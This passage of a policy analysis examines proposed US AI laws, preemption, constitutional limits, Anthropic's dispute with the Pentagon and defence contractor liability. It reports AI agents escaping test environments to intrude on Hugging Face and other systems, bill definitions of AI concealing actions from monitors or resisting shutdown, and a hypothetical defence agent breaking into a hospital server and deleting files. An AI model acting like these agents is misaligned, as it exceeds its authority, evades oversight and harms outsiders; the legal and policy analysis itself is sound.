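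## Powers proposed in the United States, and the legal limits on them

Congress could replace the three states' reporting rules with a federal system, or give federal agencies powers that no state has. Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. The other would require audits and incident reports, let the Commerce Department restrict a model, and override some state laws.

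### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). It covers AI systems whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill would impose duties on any company that runs such a system, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

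Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. A company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, and send inspectors to check that the company had obeyed. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

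The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

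The July attack looks like a loss of control, but the bill counts such events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking part in structured testing throughout. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Congress could resolve this by excluding only what an agent does inside the test environment.

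The exclusion would help OpenAI less with the RubyGems attack, which apparently came from a training run. Its effect on the Medicare intrusion is harder to predict, because OpenAI has described the work behind that intrusion as both training and evaluation.

The bill is also unclear on whether it covers systems that companies do not offer to others, such as the research model behind most of the July attack. Broadband Breakfast reads it as excluding them, but the bill applies that condition to the company, and its definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of ChatGPT and then need a kill switch for every model that was expensive enough to develop. On the narrower reading, each duty applies only to a system that itself earned $500 million the year before. That would exempt every new model until at least the January after its release,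 which Congress probably did not intend. Homeland Security could resolve this too when it updates the definitions, as it would have to do every year.

Even with both problems fixed, the bill would have done little to stop the July attack. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, and would have had until 4 August to report. The department could then have blocked further tests. A kill switch also wouldn't have changed the June decision to let the run continue, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run and chose not to.

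### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier has the duties of the tiers below it plus its own.

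| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
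| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could not comply by promising very little. Unlike Illinois's auditor, the verifier would also judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, including for internal use.

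The verifier's standard is odd, however, because safety measures count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can make that comparison with any confidence, and an optimistic enough estimate of the benefits would justify almost any model. The verifier can recommend corrections, but the bill does not expressly penalise a developer for rejecting them. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

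The FRONTIER Act has stronger incident-reporting rules than the state laws. It makes any "loss of control" of a frontier model reportable, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack. As under New York's law, the developer has 72 hours to report once it has the facts. That period would have ended by 23 July at the latest, and the government could argue that it began on 27 June, when responders saw agents moving into other parts of OpenAI's network.

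The bill would keep incident reports confidential, although Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Commerce Department would receive the reports, as would any state attorney general who asked for them, but the public would see only anonymised yearly figures. The bill would not require the developer to tell the victim, and it would not protect employees who report their employer.

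The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would not have to wait for an incident. But the bill uses California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The July attack did far less harm than that, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that the next run could be far worse.

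As introduced, the two bills would not work well together. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both, a company facing a Homeland Security shutdown order could argue that only the Commerce Department may issue one. Homeland Security would reply that it was responding to a past incident and not to an imminent risk, although in an emergency it would probably be responding to both.

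### Government testing and a register of agents

The other two proposals deal with release and commercial use. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders in September for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI systems. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The 2025 bill, S. 2938, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not release such a model without taking part and handing over whatever the department requested, which could include the model's code and weights. The penalty for breaking the rule would be at least $1 million a day.

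The public would then no longer have to rely on tests that developers choose. But the ban applies at release, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from testing a research model it never meant to release. The Energy Department would also have to contain the models it tested, which Britain's AI Security Institute failed to do in July.

In June, Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act, a consumer protection bill. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that it would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act loyally in someone else's interest. The registry could help websites decide which agents to admit, but an agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to disclose its registration.

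A fiduciary duty would also fail to protect the owner of a system that an agent intrudes on, because the agent would owe the duty to its user. The agent that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list was loyal to its user. The law would need a separate duty to respect outsiders' systems.

### The White House Accord

Companies have already accepted some of these ideas voluntarily. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

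The accord has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps the President's anger, but no fine or court order under the accord itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that did not have its yearly audit could owe $1 million a day.

Other laws might still apply to a signatory that breaks its commitments. For example, if a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could sue it for deception.

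A voluntary accord can start immediately and doesn't have to survive a constitutional challenge. But it lets the companies choose their own auditors and decide how much to tell them, and the companies could abandon it when competition increases.

### Constitutional limits on federal power

A developer could challenge a new federal law on several constitutional grounds. These challenges threaten parts of these bills more than AI regulation in general.

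*Compelled speech.* The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortions. Courts are more lenient when a business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The date and cause of an intrusion would probably count as such information, particularly in a confidential report.

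The FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish safety frameworks, like similar requirements in state laws, is more open to First Amendment challenge because developers must give their views on catastrophic risk, a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and extremism. The safety framework requirement is easier to defend because a framework mostly describes a company's own engineering and procedures. To reduce the legal risk, Congress could have companies send the more speculative assessments only to the regulator.

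*Inspection without a warrant.* In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that let police read their guest registers on demand. The Supreme Court held that a business must be able to get a neutral review of an official's demand before being penalised for refusing. It recognised exceptions for only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing.

The Kill Switch Act's on-site inspections are vulnerable to challenge under *Patel* because the bill does not mention warrants. Hawley and Blumenthal's demands for code and weights are also vulnerable, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might be if a court treated them as acting for the government. Congress could easily fix this by letting inspectors apply for an administrative warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, such a warrant can rest on a neutral inspection plan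 and does not require evidence of a crime.

*Due process in an emergency.* A company usually has a right to be heard before the government closes part of its business. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an exception that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately. The mine's owner could request temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court.

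The Kill Switch Act has a similar timetable. A company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the department didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. But the order would have no expiry date, and it would become harder to justify as more time passed after the incident.

The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable on this point. A company that applied for a hearing might wait 30 days for a decision, and courts could review a provisional order before it became final only on constitutional grounds. The company could therefore lose the use of its best model for up to 45 days because of a factual mistake.

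The right to a jury trial may also limit fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have this right when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security impose fines after its own hearing. The department could argue that *Jarkesy* doesn't apply because the Act creates a new safety duty, whereas courts have punished fraud for centuries. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the issue because the government would have to sue for a penalty.

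*Delegation to agencies.* Congress may let an agency fill in a law's details if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court last struck down a law for failing this test in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone subsidy whose size a federal agency sets. The bill lists factors for Homeland Security to consider when redefining which companies are covered, so courts would probably uphold that power too.

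*Consumers' Research* also supports the legality of the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers. The Court allowed a private company to help run the subsidy because the agency kept control. A verifier that only advises and reports would likewise leave control with the agency. Congress would take a greater legal risk if it let verifiers block a model themselves, although they would then be much more useful.

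### Can one state regulate a national industry?

State laws face a different constitutional objection. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and occasionally laws that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects customers in Texas.

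The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork its residents eat comes from other states. The Court held that a law is not invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply equally to local and out-of-state developers, so after *Ross* a challenger would have to prove that they place an excessive burden on interstate commerce, which is difficult. New York's law is safer because it covers only models with a link to the state. The objection does not apply to the federal bills.

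### The executive order of December 2025

Opponents of state AI laws have struggled to persuade Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal programme that funds broadband.

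An executive order cannot cancel a state law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and displacing state law requires similar authority. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued this since the order appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can only ask judges to find that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as conflicting with federal rules, but policy statements do not bind courts.

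The order can still put pressure on states. Colorado replaced its AI law with a less demanding one in May 2026 while it faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. No court had ruled on either suit, so the change isn't evidence that the federal government would have won, but it may show that a state will sometimes weaken a law to avoid a ruling.

### Floor or ceiling

Congress can clearly displace state law and has to decide how much of it to displace. A federal ceiling would stop states from demanding more than federal law does, while a floor would let them demand more.

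According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft in June that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill is narrower but has no time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. California could argue that its duties are not "new" because they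 predate the bill.

States would keep their general laws, so California's nuisance and unfair-competition claims against OpenAI should survive. States could probably also require developers to contain their agents, or to notify a system's owner when an agent has entered it, because neither duty clearly falls within the three areas.

But the clause would leave gaps. It would take effect on enactment, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up its reporting system. The clause would also shield every AI developer from state rules in the three areas, but the federal duties would apply only above 10²⁶ operations. A smaller model that was good at hacking could therefore be covered by neither the state rules nor the federal duties.

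On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the full text was not yet public.

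The revision would matter more for future state laws than for present ones. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, and all three states require reports of a loss of control only if someone is hurt. Either version would preempt those reporting rules. But if a state later required reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, someone would have to decide whether the shorter deadline made up for the incidents left unreported.

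Supporters of a ceiling want to spare companies from rules that differ between states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that displacing them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI. Its head, Matt Schruers, warned at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The small-business argument is a good one about AI laws in general but a weak one about the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties fall on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

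Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed even a three-year ban at the same event, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The events of 2026 support his view, since all three state laws predate the July attack and are poorly suited to it. A federal minimum standard would let states respond to the next such surprise without waiting for Congress. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, which would also reduce the differences among state laws.

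### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democratic majorities from January are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

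Trump has not signaled that he would sign AI legislation. In September he called fears of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to Solender. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, was more open, telling the Associated Press in a report carried by WFTV that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring also sees possible openings, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

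Lieu wanted a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted by then, as will the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and the AI Agent Accountability Act. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which will put him in a better position to press for his bill. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject one that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal government's.

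Democrats would find it easier to support a bill that sets a floor, but Trump would find it harder to sign, because his administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trahan may have to go ahead without Obernolte, but he is the Republican best placed to bring others with him. A short bill on shutdown and incident reporting that left state laws alone might have a better chance of passing, since it would avoid the fight over preemption.

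States may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill in Utah on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers at AI companies.

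## National defence when the capability belongs to private companies

While Congress decides how to control frontier AI developers, other parts of the American government depend on them for defence. A model that can find unknown flaws in a network can help the network's owner fix them before an attacker finds them. Only a few companies train the strongest of these models, and those companies largely decide who may use them.

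### Who gets the strongest hacking models

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared an increase in large-scale attacks using AI. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

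OpenAI has given more people access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks identities and has grown to thousands of individuals and organisations, according to CyberScoop. A second programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The more restricted tier includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can combine several flaws into one attack and refuses fewer risky requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Many defenders had found that ordinary models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups that include state and local governments.

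Federal agencies have to apply for access to private companies' models. In April OpenAI demonstrated an earlier model to about 50 federal cyber defence staff, and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as businesses. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before any outsider could use it, and later gave government partners access.

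The companies have good reason to be careful about who gets access, because a model that finds flaws for a bank will also find them for criminals. But no American law sets out which defenders they should admit first. A small hospital or water company that is not on the list must wait, and it may be attacked in the meantime.

### The two limits in Anthropic's contract

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a special version of Claude since March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

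Anthropic's terms for the military were less restrictive than its public terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

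In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. The same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* records the Pentagon's reply that it must decide what its AI tools can safely do. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

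At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's other suppliers, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

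That same week OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since his company competes with OpenAI.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits. It won one and lost the other.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The Pentagon had worried that the company could alter or disable Claude during a war, but Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that the government had punished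 Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how it works. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the statute did not require bad intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority attributed the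 exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public statements. The judges also treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as harmless error.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence that the majority accepted: Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's supposed objection to a military operation. Lin's account of both is less damaging to Anthropic. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court only had to find Hegseth's concern reasonable, and it resolved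 ambiguities in the government's favour, so even weak evidence helped the government considerably.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the second statute also required malicious intent. The majority's reading of "any person" and "manipulate" is plausible on the words alone, but it has no obvious limit. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably exclude any of them. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that this gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

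The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the exclusion under the second statute stands in the meantime. Contractors must remove Claude from defence work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

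### What each side can withhold

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the middle of an operation, because it delivers a fixed copy that runs on computers it does not control. But a company can refuse to supply its next model, and hacking ability is improving so quickly that a military without that model could be badly behind within months. In Britain's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra could take over the defended network, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do.

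A company that provides a model over the internet has more power over its customers than one that gives them a copy, because it can cut off their access immediately. It can also see what they are doing, unless the contract prevents this.

The government can withhold much more than a $200 million contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Most large technology companies do some work for the military, so Anthropic could have lost many of its best customers if they had been ordered to choose between it and the Pentagon. Lin held that the first statute did not authorise such a broad boycott.

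Both sides acted as if they needed each other. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The government could reply that it should replace a supplier gradually if that supplier is useful now but too unreliable to depend on for years. That would explain a six-month transition, but it would not explain why the government began a new collaboration.

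### The government's legal powers

A government that needs a model has several ways to get one or to influence its supplier.

| Power | What it lets the government do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Make a company accept a defence order and fill it before others | May not cover a product the company does not sell |
| Information demands | Obtain records and reports in confidence | Do not make anyone safer unless officials act on them |
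| Supply-chain exclusion | Remove a supplier from defence systems and contractors' defence work | The military loses the product too |
| Procurement conditions | Refuse to buy except on chosen terms | The supplier can walk away |
| Its own models | Set every term itself | Expensive, slow and short of staff |

The first two powers come from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and must renew periodically. Title I lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. If Anthropic had sold all its computing capacity to banks, the President could have used Title I to require it to serve the military first.

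It is much less clear that the Act could have forced Anthropic to remove its two restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions were among those terms, since the military had accepted them for months. The government would answer that price and delivery are terms of sale but a veto over missions is not. A supplier can also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years. That exception would let a developer refuse to supply an internal research model like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

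A retrained Claude would arguably also be a new product. The government has used the Act more often to give a customer's orders priority than to make a company design something it objects to. If a court allowed such an order, the government would have to rely on engineers who disagreed with the task, and it would be hard to tell whether poor work was due to reluctance.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand records and reports. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Without waiting for Congress, a president could issue a new order requiring developers to report how often their agents leave their test environments. A developer might argue that this requirement had too little to do with the Act's purpose of maintaining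 defence supplies.

Exclusion is the bluntest of these powers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the appeals court has allowed a tool meant for hostile suppliers to be used against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. The ruling is worrying for the control of agents because, if training a model to refuse surveillance counts as manipulation, training it to stay out of systems that nobody has authorised it to enter might too. On the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could object to such training, though it would be foolish to and has not said that it does.

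Procurement conditions are more promising. Hegseth used them to demand fewer restrictions, but the Pentagon could also use them to require tamper-proof logs, a tested way to halt an agent, and prompt notice to the owner of any outside system the agent enters. This needs no new statute, and developers that want Pentagon contracts would have to comply.

Building its own models would end the government's dependence on private AI developers. This would be very expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's cloud contracts of around $450 billion over seven to ten years come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with an American defence budget of roughly $900 billion. Much of that computing serves Anthropic's customers, so a purely military programme would need less. Finding the staff would be harder than finding the money. The government could adapt an open-weight model much sooner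 if it accepted one weaker than the best available.

### How defence work can shield a developer

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, claiming that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can prove that:

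- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not

The Court reasoned that the design was really the government's decision. A jury that punished the contractor would be second-guessing the military, and the contractor would add the cost to its prices.

AI models fit these conditions poorly. An officer can approve the drawing of a hatch, but nobody writes a specification for each of a model's behaviours, and the developer often discovers them only through testing. An instruction to "defend the network" is not precise. A developer would have a better defence if the military had examined and chosen a particular behaviour, such as following attackers into other people's systems.

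The Supreme Court refused to extend this defence in April 2026. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, a soldier sued a contractor over a suicide bombing on an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for the contractor, which allegedly failed to supervise him as its contract required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), six justices held that a contractor generally has this defence only for conduct the government asked for. Three dissenters feared that such lawsuits would bring secret documents and military decisions before juries. The majority's test, as quoted by the law firm Bracewell (2026), is whether the government "required or authorized" the action.

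*Hencely* makes the wording of defence contracts very important. If a contract requires an agent to stay inside military networks and the agent leaves them, the developer will struggle to claim that the government wanted the intrusion, and so remains open to lawsuits by third parties.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives companies broader protection. They are not liable for damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Companies have mostly used it in disputes with customers whose deliveries were late because military orders came first. A developer sued by the victim of an intrusion would also try to use it, and the result would probably depend on what the order required. An order to supply a model quickly does not require the model to break into anything, but an order to remove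 its safeguards comes much closer to requiring that.

Section 707 does not require the government to reimburse companies for legal claims against them. The manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military bought for the Vietnam War, settled with veterans and then sought reimbursement from the government. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

The government can instead agree in advance to cover a developer's liability. Public Law 85-804, from 1958, lets defence agencies indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks that their insurance does not cover. The Army used it in 1998 for the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine. The indemnity does not apply if the contractor's senior managers were guilty of wilful misconduct or bad faith. Indemnity is much better for victims than immunity, because they can still be compensated. But it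 weakens the developer's reason to be careful, since carelessness that falls short of wilful misconduct or bad faith costs it little more than its insurance premium.

Secrecy can defeat a claim that the law otherwise allows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, and the Supreme Court accepted that it could withhold military secrets from a lawsuit. When the report became public decades later, critics pointed out that it contained a good deal about poor maintenance and little about secret equipment. The victim of an intrusion by a military AI agent might not even learn whose agent it was.

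AI regulations also make exceptions for defence. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that their suppliers or users put to work exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act still covers a system sold to both armies and businesses, as well as a military system later used for civilian work. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

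### An agent follows an attacker into a hospital

Suppose the Army buys an agent to defend the network of a base in Texas. Hackers attack the base through a server they have hijacked at a nearby hospital. The agent traces the attack to the server, breaks in and deletes files to stop the attack. The hospital's records system goes down for two days. Nobody is hurt, but the hospital cancels operations and loses $6 million.

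| What happened before the intrusion | The developer's position | The hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Army specified that the agent may enter outside systems, and the developer disclosed the dangers it knew of | Probably protected by *Boyle* | Must try to sue the government |
| The contract confined the agent to Army networks | Not protected after *Hencely* | Can sue for negligence, if courts allow recovery of its losses |
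| The developer knew from tests that the agent strays, and hid it | Not protected; may lose any indemnity too | Has its best case |
| A Defense Production Act order made the developer remove the safeguard that would have stopped the agent | Can argue for immunity under section 707 | Must try to sue the government |

Suing the government is difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue for negligence by federal employees, but excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. Letting an agent pursue attackers beyond the base would probably count as such a decision. The hospital would have a stronger claim if the officer on duty had ignored Army rules requiring an officer to approve each entry into an outside system, because the officer would have had no discretion to break a binding rule. In wartime, a separate exception for combat might still block the claim.

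In the second version, the hospital would still have to overcome the economic-loss rule, just as a civilian agent's victim would have to. If it won the full $6 million and the developer had $1 million of insurance, taxpayers would pay the other $5 million under a Public Law 85-804 indemnity.

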